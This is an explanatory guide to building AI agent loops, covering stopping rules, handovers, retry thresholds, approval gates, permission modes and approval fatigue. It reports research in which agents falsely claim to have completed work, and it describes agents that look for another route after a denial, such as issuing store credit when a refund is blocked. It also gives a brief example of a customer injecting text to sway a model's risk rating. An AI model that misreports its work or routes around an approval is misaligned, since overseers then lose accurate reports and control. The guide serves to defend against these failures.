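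*d*<sub>t</sub> = 1 − cos(*e*<sub>t</sub>, *e*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Identical meanings give a distance of 0. The loop stops once the distance has stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. On the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances in rounds 2, 3 and 4 were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The loop therefore stopped at round 4, while a cap would have let it run to round 6.

Shrivastava tuned the rule on 20 questions and tested it on 60 more from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. For each question, the agents produced one full sequence of drafts, and Shrivastava applied every stopping rule to that sequence so that chance differences in the writing could not cause differences between the rules. A model scored answer quality from 0 to 1.

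| Stopping rule | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the meaning settles | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three rounds | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full version, with a quality score in every round | +129% | −0.004 |

The 38% saving came with no detectable loss of quality, but the scores were too noisy for a formal test to confirm that any loss was smaller than 0.02. A plain cap of three rounds saved more at about the same quality. Among the practical rules, stopping at the first draft cost the least and scored the highest. The experiment shows that six rounds were too many for these questions, and it gives little reason to prefer the semantic rule to a lower cap. Shrivastava acknowledges that HotpotQA's short answers leave little room for revision to help. The full version cost more than twice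 as much as the six-round loop because it called the scoring model in every round.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised quality by 0.115, but none of the rules could identify that draft in advance. Similarly, Anthropic reports that one of its engineers had Claude redesign web pages over 5 to 15 rounds and regularly preferred a middle version to the last. A builder whose agent revises its work should keep the earlier versions.

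Shrivastava also withdraws a claim from an earlier version of the project that the cycle of writing and criticism is a Banach contraction, a process that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor at each step and so must settle on a single result. Nobody has proved this of a language model, whose output can also differ when it receives the same input twice. Shrivastava still proves that the loop ends, which follows from its cap on rounds. In the test, the distances fell on average but fell at every step in only about 5% of sequences, and an answer that does settle may still be wrong.

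### False completion

Agents often report work that they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, in tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. The GPT models ran in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. The files fitted within every model's context window, and the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

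The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. By this lenient measure, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. When Claude Opus 5 missed files, it always either admitted the gap or claimed a complete review, and it made that false claim in 36 of its 100 runs. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 8 runs but did not mention the gap in 54. Agents had no test they could run to prove these reviews were complete, so the rates may be lower for work like the auth.ts repair.

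In all these cases the record of tool calls contradicted the final response, so a careful reader could have caught the error, but models may not read the record carefully enough. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which a program compared the final state of the system with what the customer had asked for. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, or about 6% of all the conversations.

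Advani then asked five models to pick out the false successes from a sample of conversations. The best result was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judges were given the full specification of the task. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success, but false successes also contain them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models might do better, but the result is a reason to doubt any evaluator that only reads the conversation.

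False success was much rarer where something outside the agent could check the work. It made up 45% of the failures in airline conversations and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Telecoms may differ in other ways, and Advani wants evidence from more such settings before concluding that the checks caused the difference. Research on coding agents also supports the idea that outside checks help. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the agents' own reasoning overlooked their errors in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes.

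A deterministic check can still pass when an agent has broken procedure. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27–78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark. These runs passed because the benchmark's program checked only the final state, which was correct.

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the same problem with Codex Goals, which the security company used to search open-source software for bugs. Codex tended to skip parts of the code even when engineers asked it to read everything. The company built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, so its engineers no longer depend on Codex's own account. They also ask Codex to list the ways a lazy model could satisfy a draft Goal, and then to tighten the criteria before the run starts. When the company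 searched the Rust compiler for bugs, two different models had to accept each finding before a person reviewed it.

Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and instructs Codex to keep looking. This helps keep the agent from giving up early, but the code may contain no bug of the kind requested, so a Goal written this way needs a budget.

### How much the companies leave to a model

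Anthropic and OpenAI both know that agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished. Anthropic's *Outcomes* describes agents as "good at producing things that look done", and Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours. Anthropic's main remedy is to have a different model judge whether the work is finished, while OpenAI's is to leave that judgement to the working model but require better evidence.

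The fullest account of Anthropic's approach comes from the engineer who had Claude redesign web pages. Agents asked to judge their own work confidently praised mediocre results. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the working agent critical of its own work. In a system for building whole applications, the working agent and the evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before each stage. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would. A stage, which in one case had 27 criteria, failed if it scored below the threshold on any of them.

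A single agent working from the same prompt produced a game maker whose games did not respond to the controls. The full system produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The system also had a planner, so the evaluator accounts for only part of the improvement. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because at first it found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. When a more capable model became available, the engineer cut the evaluator back to one check at the end, and concluded that it is worth its cost only for tasks the working model cannot reliably do alone. Anthropic claims in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) that its separate grader raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, but this is the company's own test and the announcement does not describe the tasks.

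That evaluator used the application, whereas the one behind `/goal` only reads the conversation, as Advani's judges did, so the engineer's experience is weak support for `/goal`. A fresh model is not biased by having produced the earlier reasoning, but it still depends on whatever evidence the working model produced.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes in detail how an employee had Codex build a design tool over about 25 hours. The plan divided the work into milestones, each with acceptance criteria and commands to verify them, and Codex had to fix any failure before moving on. Codex produced about 30,000 lines of code, which the employee describes as working but not ready for production. This was a single experiment with no comparison run, so it doesn't establish how much the checks contributed.

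OpenAI's *Follow a goal* is less strict. It says that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", although OpenAI's other guide rules out confidence as grounds for marking a Goal complete. It also tells users that they need not monitor Codex. Users who don't will depend on Codex to audit its own work.

Both companies' `/goal` commands leave a model to decide whether the work is finished. In Claude Code, Anthropic also lets developers give that decision to a script, which runs through a Stop hook. Where a reliable test exists, the safest arrangement is to have such a script run it, using test files that the agent cannot edit. For work that a test cannot assess, such as a research brief or a page design, a separate evaluator should at least be able to open the finished product, and a person should check a sample of what it approves.

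## Handing over when the agent is stuck or unsure

Some runs never meet their completion condition because the agent lacks a password, misunderstands the request or keeps trying repairs that fail. An iteration limit will eventually end such a run, but usually with an error that only the program receives. A handover passes the task to a person, who may have what the agent lacks. The builder has to decide what triggers the handover and what information the person receives.

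### Failure thresholds and blockers

In its practical guide, OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's retries or actions and escalating to a person when the agent exceeds the limit. Its example is a support agent that still does not understand what a customer wants after several attempts. OpenAI considers human intervention especially important early in deployment, because it helps the builder find failures and unusual cases and turn them into tests.

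OpenAI doesn't suggest how many attempts to allow, and "retries or actions" covers two different counts. Retries count failures, whereas actions include everything the agent does, so a limit on actions works much like a turn cap that ends in an escalation. A long job that is going well could exceed a limit on actions without reaching a limit on retries.

Counting retries also requires a definition of failure. In the auth.ts repair, the three tests that failed in turn 1 were the problem the user had reported. If every failing test run counted as a failed attempt, the count would be one before Claude had tried a fix. Counting only test runs that fail after an edit would make more sense, perhaps ignoring an edit that reduces the failures from three to one. Customer service has no tests to run, so the software needs another signal, such as how many clarifying questions the agent has asked.

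Schluntz and Zhang of Anthropic suggest that agents can pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they meet blockers, neither of which depends on counting attempts. A checkpoint is a planned stop, for example after the agent has written its plan, and it happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. It lets a person catch an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing, but it also takes up that person's time on runs that are going well. A blocker is an obstacle that the agent cannot get past alone, such as a missing password. Retrying will not help, so there is no reason to delay asking a person.

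The blocked stop condition in Codex Goals is a written version of the same idea. In the checkout example from the previous section, a script could detect that the benchmark won't run, but Codex must judge whether a valid path remains.

OpenAI lists four states for a Goal (active, paused, complete and budget-limited), and none means "blocked". So when Codex stops to report a blocker, the Goal seems to stay active, and the software may start another stretch of work before its rule against continuations without tool calls takes effect. The user will find the explanation in the thread, but a program that monitors the Goal's state may be unable to distinguish a blocked Goal from one still in progress.

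An agent that hits a blocker can still do useful work on the rest of the job. OpenAI describes a Goal in which Codex tried to reproduce the results of a finance paper on hedging. The paper did not include the random seeds, training data paths or saved models, so exact reproduction was impossible. Codex rebuilt the parts it could test, trained approximate replacements for others, and labelled the exact replay as blocked.

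### Counting failures or trusting the model's judgement

A counter in code works regardless of how the model assesses its own progress. However, it only counts failures that the software detects, so the false successes that Advani found would not have raised the count. A counter also lets the agent use all its attempts on a hopeless task, even when the first error message shows that the agent has no access to the file.

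A model can stop at that first error and explain it. Relying on the model's judgement fails when it mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one, as agents often seem to, because nothing then prompts it to request help. Models can also request help too often, which wastes people's time and may lead them to ignore the requests.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system, in use with real customers, that combines the two methods. For each message, the software retrieves entries from a collection of frequently asked questions (FAQs) and applies business rules to the information it has about the case. The model then chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand over to human staff. Code counts the clarifying questions and the signals that a handover may be needed across messages, and decides when the model must stop asking questions.

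The code also ultimately controls handovers. A single message that mentions a human representative may not trigger a handover, because the decision depends on the state of the whole conversation. This prevents handovers caused by a stray keyword, but a customer who wants a person might have to ask twice. The software resets the counts when the customer changes the subject, so confusion over a refund doesn't affect the count for a later question about delivery. However, a customer who moves back and forth between subjects could stay with a confused agent for longer than the builder intended. Wu and colleagues treat their thresholds as configuration and don't claim experimental support for them.

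### When to persist and when to ask

A builder who relies on the model's judgement has to influence it through the prompt. OpenAI's advice on this has changed several times in little more than a year. The *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, included a sample prompt that told the model never to stop or hand back when uncertain, but to work out the most reasonable approach and continue. For builders who wanted less searching, OpenAI suggested a fixed budget of tool calls. It also recommended an "escape hatch", a clause that let the model proceed even if its answer might not be fully correct.

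By December, OpenAI (2025) was recommending that a model respond to an ambiguous request by asking up to three precise questions or presenting two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised builders of coding agents to state explicitly when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, deals with a model that may ask too often. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it can stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. OpenAI offers prompts for builders who want more independence:

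- The model should persist until it has achieved the user's goal, taking steps such as resolving conflicts between versions of the code, unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible.
- It should treat "can you..." as a request to do the work, and should not settle for a partial solution to save time or tokens.
- Before asking anything, it should finish the work it already has permission to do, so that the person has a concrete result to approve.

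The last of these suits questions about permission. If an agent has built a website and needs approval to publish it, the person can look at the site and decide. It works less well for questions about what the person wants, such as whether the site should be in English or French, which the agent would do better to ask before writing 40 pages. As a compromise, the model can ask a question and keep working on other parts while it waits, which OpenAI says it already does by default.

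Some unnecessary pauses come from the builder's own files. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is sensitive to instructions in skills (guidance files an agent loads for particular kinds of work), and that unclear or conflicting instructions can make the model stop early. OpenAI suggests asking the model to name the file that caused a pause and quote the relevant instruction.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives builders two prompts for setting Claude's default behavior. With one, Claude makes changes even when the user's intent is unclear; with the other, it only researches and recommends until the user explicitly asks for changes. For very long jobs, Anthropic suggests telling Claude to be as persistent as possible and never to stop early because of its token budget. Otherwise, Claude may try to wrap up as its context window fills, which is unnecessary if the software will compact the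 conversation anyway.

By contrast, another of Anthropic's prompts instructs Claude to tell the user if a task is unreasonable or infeasible, or if any of the tests are wrong, rather than work around the problem. Anthropic also has a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 that forbids destructive shortcuts around obstacles, such as skipping a safety check or discarding unfamiliar files that may be somebody's unfinished work.

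OpenAI's prompts for GPT-6 contain no tool-call budget. When Claude Opus 4.6 explores too much, Anthropic recommends more targeted instructions and, if those don't work, a lower effort setting. A builder who wants a firm limit on tool calls would therefore do best to set it in code.

Prompts of this kind also go out of date. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 needs different prompting for finishing long tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for early stopping. Anthropic also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models like Claude Opus 5 without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Good coding scores don't show that a model asks for help at the right time, so builders should test this separately when they change models.

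Advice to persist can conflict with advice to escalate. If a builder copies OpenAI's instruction not to settle for a partial solution and also adopts the failure threshold from its practical guide, then after three failed repairs the prompt favours a fourth attempt, while the threshold requires a handover. The prompting guides resolve the conflict over risk by telling the agent to persist with reversible work and ask before doing anything destructive, but they give much less guidance on repeated failure. An agent could make the same harmless, useless edit ten times and still be following OpenAI's prompt. Anthropic's instruction to report infeasible tasks would cover this case only if Claude concludes that the task is infeasible.

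The blocked stop condition handles the conflict better because the instruction to continue and the exception to it are in the same text. For the auth.ts job, a builder could write "Continue until all the tests pass. If three different repairs fail, stop and report what you tried." The software should also count the repairs so that the limit doesn't depend only on the model's count.

### Choosing a threshold

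The right number of attempts depends on how many tasks are impossible and how likely another attempt is to work. Suppose 80% of tasks are solvable, with an even chance of success on each attempt, and the other 20% are impossible. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. After *n* failures, the probability that the task is impossible is

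*P* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>).

For example, 800 of 1,000 tasks might be solvable. The first attempt solves 400 of them, the second 200 and the third 100. After three failures, 100 solvable tasks remain alongside the 200 impossible ones, so the chance that a remaining task is impossible is 200/300, or 67%. After five failures, only 25 solvable tasks remain, and the chance is 200/225, or 89%.

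| Failures so far | Chance that the task is impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Solvable tasks handed over if the agent stops here (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 400 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 200 |
| 3 | 67% | 17% | 100 |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 50 |
| 5 | 89% | 6% | 25 |

Raising the limit from three attempts to five would avoid 75 handovers to people per 1,000 tasks. It would take 550 more attempts, or about seven for each handover avoided, because 300 tasks would get a fourth attempt and 250 a fifth.

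Another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the cost of a handover, is more than the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $0.50 and a handover takes $4 of someone's time, the chance needs to be above 12.5%. The agent should then make a fourth attempt, which has a 17% chance of success, but not a fifth, which has a 10% chance. In customer service, each attempt also takes the customer's time and patience. If that raises the cost of an attempt to $1.20, the chance needs to be above 30%, and the agent should hand over after two failures.

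The result depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks. If only 5% were impossible, the chance that a task is impossible after three failures would be about 30% instead of 67%, and a higher limit would make sense.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent solves 400 of the 800 solvable tasks on its first attempt and misunderstands the other 400 in the same way every time. After one failure, 600 tasks remain, including 200 impossible ones, and the same 600 remain after five failures. The chance that a remaining task is impossible is still 33%, not the 89% the formula gives, yet the next attempt has no chance of succeeding. The agent should hand over after one failure, and a person could still solve two-thirds of the tasks it hands over. Repeated failure may therefore be strong evidence that the agent can't solve a task but only weak evidence that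 the task is impossible.

Attempts in the same conversation are especially likely to resemble each other, because the model's earlier reasoning is part of its input each time. Anthropic also warns that Claude's performance gets worse as its context window fills, which would make later attempts weaker. Before involving a person, the software could make the next attempt less like the last by starting a new conversation with a short note of what failed, or by giving the task to a different model.

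Dependence between attempts can also help. If each failing test narrows down the cause of a bug, the fourth repair may be more likely to work than the first, and a strict limit would stop the agent just as it was getting close to a fix.

Builders can apply the cost rule without knowing how dependent the attempts are, by recording how often the agent's second, third and fourth attempts succeed and using those rates. If third attempts almost never work, the limit should be two, whether the tasks are impossible or the agent keeps making the same mistake. A person would have to look at the tasks the agent handed over to find out which.

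### What the person needs to know

The person who takes over has not followed the run and may have only a minute to decide what to do. Suppose the auth.ts repair had gone badly because two of the tests contradicted each other. A useful handover would contain six things:

| Part | In the stuck auth.ts job |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make all the auth.ts tests pass without editing the tests |
| Work done | Two of the three failing tests now pass |
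| Failed attempts | Three changes to the login timeout, each of which fixed one test and broke another |
| Reason for stopping | One test requires a login to last 30 minutes and another requires 60 |
| Saved state | The two working repairs are saved, and the timeout code is back to its original form |
| Decision needed | Which duration is correct, and may the agent change the other test? |

The last row saves the most time. Someone who knows the product could answer the question about the timeout at once, whereas "I couldn't fix the tests" would leave them to investigate from the beginning. The list of failed attempts keeps the person from repeating them. The reason for stopping helps them choose a remedy, since a larger budget may be enough for a run that used up its budget but won't help if two tests contradict each other.

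If Codex is blocked, OpenAI's example Goal similarly requires it to report the paths it attempted, the evidence it gathered, the blocker and the next input it needs. Codex doesn't have to restate the goal or describe the saved files, since both are already in the thread, but a handover to someone outside the thread should include them. That handover should also include the test output itself, not only the agent's account of it, because agents often overclaim.

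Anthropic recommends keeping records throughout a long job. Claude can track the status of each test in a structured file, write free-form notes on its progress, and save versions of its code in Git so that it can return to them. Anthropic intends these records to help Claude continue in a new context window, but they would be equally useful to a person taking over. They also remain available if the agent is cut off before it can write a final report.

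In Wu and colleagues' customer-service system, staff receive the customer's latest message, the relevant part of the conversation, the agent's attempted answer, up to 50 FAQ entries that the software considered, and the results of the business rules. They can mark the entry the agent should have used. If the software found that entry but ranked it too low, the correction can become training data for the ranking model. If no entry covers the question, somebody needs to write one. A handover can therefore help with later customers too, which is the benefit OpenAI expects from human intervention early in deployment.

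After the launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.00% of an equally large sample from the older system, which only retrieved FAQ entries. In a separate test on 200 conversations, the new system handled 86.5% correctly. Retraining the ranking model raised this to 88.5%, and training the model that makes the final choice instead raised it to 90.5%. A conversation counted as correct only if every turn was correct, including any clarifying questions and handovers. The researchers had not yet fully labelled the system's actions, and they give no separate accuracy for handovers. The system as a whole seems to have improved, but we can't tell from these figures whether it handed over at the right moments.

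These products have no common format for handovers. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose one in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. Their protocol would make each handover a structured record that can move between systems, with a permanent log of who did what. It would also have a separate label for an agent's decision to abstain, to distinguish it from silence, a timeout or a failure. Anthropic's SDK has no such label. CHAP is a version 0.2 draft, and Shahid and colleagues expect parts of it to change.

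### Requirements that weaken in the summary

A handover can mention every important fact and still mislead. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens when one language model passes work to another. They did not test handovers to people.

Each of the 1,296 trials involved an invented office task with an unmet requirement. In one, an agent had to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval was missing. A model with all the information first identified the problem correctly. A model then wrote a handoff, and another model call read it and chose an action without access to the full policy. One handoff described the missing approval as "a formality" to complete later. The model that read it acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway.

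The researchers compared handoffs that stated the requirement directly with others that presented it in ways likely to weaken it:

| How the handoff presented the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised several times over | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Placed after an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
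| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised in a format designed to keep the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summaries damaged the requirement most often, but leaving it to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. An agent can also act correctly after a poor handoff, so a builder who checks only the final action may not notice that information is missing from the record.

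Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four pieces of information: that work must stop, what requirement is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may safely do in the meantime. The receiving models chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of 128 runs without the repair and in none with it. The instruction to stop mattered most, since the models chose the forbidden action in 7.0% of runs when it was left out and in none when any one of the other three was. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the unmet requirement lowered the rate of forbidden actions only from 81.2% to 73.4%.

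A second remedy had the receiving model check for authorisation before acting, but did not repair the handoff. This reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Like an approval gate, the check protects one action, but anyone who reads the handoff later still gets the weakened version.

These rates don't apply directly to people. The researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the requirement, and they had the receiving model treat the handoff as authoritative and its caveats as no reason to stop. A person could be suspicious of the word "formality" and look up the policy, but a busy person might accept it, especially if the agent had been reliable until then. Either way, the agent can word its handover more carefully. In the auth.ts job, "Do not release this code until someone has chosen the timeout" is harder to misread than "timeout to be confirmed".

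## Approval before risky actions

An agent can do damage without getting stuck. A customer service agent might misread an order number and refund the wrong person on its first attempt, and a failure threshold would not catch this mistake. An approval gate covers this case by pausing the run before a particular action until a person or a policy allows it.

OpenAI's practical guide lists risky actions as the second of two triggers for human intervention. It says sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions should have human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Its examples are cancelling customers' orders, authorising large refunds and making payments.

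### Rating the risk

To put this into practice, OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk. Four factors go into the rating: whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and its financial impact. The software can then respond to a high rating by running an extra check or escalating to a person. OpenAI gives no sample ratings, but three actions show how the factors might combine:

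| Action | Access | Reversible | Permissions needed | Financial impact | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a product manual | Read | Nothing to reverse | Access to one folder | None | Low |
| Sending an email to a customer | Write | No | Sending in the company's name | Usually small | Medium |
| Issuing a $500 refund | Write | With difficulty | Access to payments | $500 | High |

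A single risk rating for a tool can be too coarse. A refund tool can pay out $5 or $500, and an email tool can send a delivery date or the whole customer list. A builder could split the refund tool into one for small amounts and one for large amounts, and require approval only for large refunds. Reading can also be risky, since an agent that reads a file of passwords can later put them in an email.

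AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts actions into tiers. The agent can read without approval, but low-risk writes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion, and messages to people outside the company need stricter approval, which can mean one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel. This puts an email to someone outside the company in the same tier as a refund, although a builder using OpenAI's four factors could easily rate the email lower. A company that sends hundreds of routine emails a day would need many reviewers to follow AWS's baseline.

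AWS also recommends that the rating reflect circumstances such as the time of day and how often similar requests have arrived. A fifth refund to the same account within an hour might need approval even if the first did not. Fixed rules should determine the final rating, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent can be manipulated. A customer could write "this is a routine, low-risk refund", hoping the model will repeat that assessment.

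### How the gate works in OpenAI's SDK

Suppose a support agent decides to refund $500 and the builder has marked the refund tool as needing approval. The SDK holds the refund until the application approves or rejects it, and the application then resumes the run from a saved snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the application can store the snapshot if the review will take time, so a manager can answer the next morning. By then a colleague may already have paid the refund, so the tool should check the order again before paying.

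The SDK cannot detect whether a person made the decision. OpenAI's sample code for cancelling an order prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending request in a loop. The sample is only a demonstration, but a builder who pasted it into a product would have an approval step that approves every request without human review.

The approval gate still works when a second agent makes the request, whether after a handoff or inside a nested call. OpenAI's guardrails are automatic checks on an agent's input, output and tools, but input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises builders to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

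Agents are designed to look for another route after a denial, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. An agent that cannot issue a refund might issue $500 of store credit instead, so the builder needs an approval step on every tool that can give money away.

### Claude's permission modes

Anthropic's SDK puts each request through up to six checks, in this order: hooks (scripts the builder supplies), rules that deny, rules that require asking, the permission mode, rules that allow, and a callback (a function in the builder's application that can ask a person). The software enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in the prompt does not change them.

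The mode determines what happens to most requests that no rule covers. The table applies when the file is in the agent's working directory and the builder has added custom tools for email and refunds.

| Mode | Reading a file | Sending an email or issuing a refund |
|---|---|---|
| `default` | Runs | Goes to the callback; denied if there is none |
| `acceptEdits` | Runs | Same as `default` (the mode only adds approval for file operations) |
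| `dontAsk` | Runs | Denied |
| `auto` | Runs | A separate model decides |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs |

In `plan` mode, Claude researches and proposes changes without editing the source files, and the user approves the plan as a whole.

The denial in the first row protects builders who forget about approvals, because an overnight agent without a callback can read the manual but cannot send money. OpenAI's SDK does the opposite, at least in its sample code, and requires approval only for tools the builder marks.

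Claude Code used to start in `default` mode, labeled Manual in the interface. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on most plans, and newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Agents built with the SDK still start in `default`.

In Anthropic's SDK, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that need no approval, not the only tools the agent may use. An agent with only `Read` on the list can still edit files and run commands in `bypassPermissions` mode. In the TypeScript SDK, marking a custom tool `always_ask` doesn't guarantee a request for approval, because three of the modes can approve the call before it reaches the callback. A builder who wants a person to see every large refund can write an ask rule, which applies even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

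Any approval step also needs a rule for when nobody answers. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the software contacts a second reviewer or falls back to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. In auto mode, Claude Code shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. If nobody answers in time, it denies the command. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and denies these commands immediately.

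### Agents that operate a browser or a computer

Some agents work by clicking and typing in ordinary applications. Such an agent issues a refund through a payments website with the same clicking tool it uses to open the manual, so the builder has no separate refund tool to rate for risk. The consequences of a click depend on which button the agent clicks.

Codex asks for permission for each application or website, and permission to use a payments site is much broader than permission to issue one refund. Requests to use a desktop app go directly to the user, even if the user has turned on automated review for other actions. In the browser, requests to access a new website can go to the automated reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

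In Claude's browser extension, auto mode checks what an action would do. By default, it blocks actions that could send page content, cookies or login details to another site, but lets Claude open an address the user has named. These defaults protect data better than money, since a mistaken refund on the correct website sends nothing to another site. Where a payment service offers an API, builders can avoid this gap by giving the agent a dedicated refund tool with its own approval gate, and not giving the agent a login to the website.

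### When a review is worth its cost

Asking is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs. If *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, and *c* the cost of a review, the builder should ask when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and a review takes $1 of somebody's time. The losses for the emails below are guesses.

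| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected saving if the reviewer catches 80% of errors | Expected saving if the reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a product manual | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 refund | $5 | $0.08 | $0.01 |
| Routine email | $20 | $0.32 | $0.04 |
| $500 refund | $500 | $8.00 | $1.00 |
| Email with customer records attached | $5,000 | $80.00 | $10.00 |

An attentive reviewer is worth paying for when the possible loss is above $62.50, as it is for the large refund and the email with records attached. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, that threshold rises to $500. Reviewing the large refund then saves $1 and costs $1, so the company gains nothing.

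The formula leaves out the loss from wrongly rejecting a good action. It also treats a small chance of ruin like any other expected loss, but a company may reasonably require approval for an action that could bankrupt it, regardless of the formula's result.

The same formula makes OpenAI's phrase about growing confidence somewhat more specific. With an attentive reviewer, checking a $500 refund stops being worthwhile when the agent's error rate falls below 0.25%. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent cases, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit of its error rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The builder would therefore need about 1,200 large refunds without a mistake before removing the gate. Someone would also have to verify those refunds afterwards, because a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an action was correct.

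### Approval fatigue

How likely a reviewer is to notice an error depends partly on how many requests they have already seen. People who receive frequent requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Suppose a company issues 95 refunds of $5 and five of $500 in a day, 2% of refunds are wrong, and each review costs $1. If a person reviews only the five large refunds and catches 80% of the errors, the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,500 = $40, and the reviews cost $5. If the person reviews all 100 and therefore catches only 10% of the errors, the expected saving falls to 0.02 × 0.1 × $2,975 = $5.95, and the cost rises to $100.

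The most direct evidence of fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. For its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, reviewing a $500 refund would be worth $1.70 early in a session and $0.50 after 50 or more prompts.

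The testers knew they were in a study and that the code was not theirs, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. The drop within sessions is harder to dismiss, although it could partly reflect differences between people who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Plans may need correcting more often than commands, but one plan also takes less attention than dozens of separate commands and is easier to understand.

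Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, is approving whatever code is inside that file. A tired reviewer is unlikely to notice a mistake in "Run `issue_refund(8841, 500)`?" but would easily see it in "Refund $500 on order 8841? The customer paid $50."

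AWS advises showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences of the action, so that they don't have to read raw logs. The reasoning needs care because a persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to approve a bad action.

People also avoid the prompts by approving whole classes of action in advance. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine work if they cover a specific command or resource and somebody can revoke them, but it rules out any that cover every future use of a type of operation. Under this rule, a user could pre-approve refunds of up to $20 on delivered orders, but not all refunds. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust, so software that learns from past clicks shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

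### Automated review

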